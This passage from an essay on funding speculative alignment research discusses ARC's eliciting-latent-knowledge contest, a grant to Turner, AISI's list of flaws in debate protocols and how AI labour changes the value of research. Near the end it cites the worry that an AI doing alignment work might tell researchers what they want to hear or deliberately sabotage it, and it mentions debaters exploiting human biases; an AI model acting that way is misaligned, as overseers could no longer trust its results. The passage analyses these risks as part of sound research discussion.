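Paying for each new counterexample is a sensible way to value ideas that will probably fail, because it rewards what others can learn from the failure. But the contest produced less variety than the number of entries suggests. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and it underestimated how similar the proposals would be. More than half of the entries it credited by name for its main prizes tried to make the reporter useful to another AI. One participant later wrote that the contest had taught many newcomers to think about alignment,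 but he sympathized with the view that it reduced independent thinking. He would also have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk, instead of rejecting each one after a single counterexample.

Funders can also support a person without believing in the idea. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks, gave Turner $30,000 while he was working on impact measures. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the fund's explanation, thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems. But he admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, developed his own ideas early and asked for public criticism. He stressed that the fund was endorsing this process, not the research direction.

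Turner later reached a similar verdict on the direction, and his work on power-seeking, which grew out of it, was more influential. This is one example in favour of funding people over ideas. But such a grant gives the researcher little reason to stop, and Turner later thought he should have stopped much earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work to repair particular ideas. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, states that all the debate protocols up to 2025 are "insufficient in at least some way" and asks for better ones. It then lists their flaws as ten smaller problems. For example, prover-estimator debate no longer lets the debaters answer each other with counterarguments, so AISI asks whether a new protocol could restore these without bringing back obfuscated arguments. It also asks whether the estimator's exponentially long calculation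 is necessary, and whether a protocol could stop debaters from exploiting biases that people share.

A list of a protocol's known problems makes it easier to judge the next protocol, because people can check which problems it removes and whether it adds others. In cryptography, such comparisons let researchers see that they needed steadily less from multilinear maps. But a list can also keep people working on a protocol whose basic idea is wrong, since its items matter only if debate is worth repairing. AISI partly guards against this by asking for entirely different approaches in the same agenda.

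### If AI makes research cheaper

AI systems can already write proposals and look for flaws in them. How much this helps depends on which part of the cost falls. Suppose 0.9 of the long shot's cost of 1 comes from developing the idea and 0.1 from checking it. If AI reduces the development cost to zero, the reservation price rises from 80 to 98. If development accounts for only 0.1 of the cost and checking for 0.9, the price rises only to 82. False successes would matter more than either cost. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a false success, as before, the price would be about 41 even if development were free and checking cost 0.1.

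Carlsmith, a philosopher writing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, sees the difficulty of checking research as a possible barrier to automating alignment work. He is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He thinks much experimental alignment work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder to check because people judge it mainly by thinking about it, and alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work is good. Researchers also usually have evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may not have such evidence about an AI, which might tell them what they want to hear or deliberately sabotage the work.

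His plan is to automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. This would favour partial ideas that come with a test. An attack on a signature scheme is easy to check because anyone can run it, so AI labour can quickly show which schemes are weak. A proposal for eliciting latent knowledge has no such test, and a thousand new proposals might mostly repeat the families ARC has already seen.

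AI also makes failure stories easier to invent. Christiano's low bar for these stories was reasonable when a few people were thinking of them without AI. If an AI can produce plausible stories faster than anyone can refute them, every proposal will have some that nobody has answered. Researchers would then need to estimate how likely each story is, or find experiments that settle it, before they stop work on a proposal because of it.
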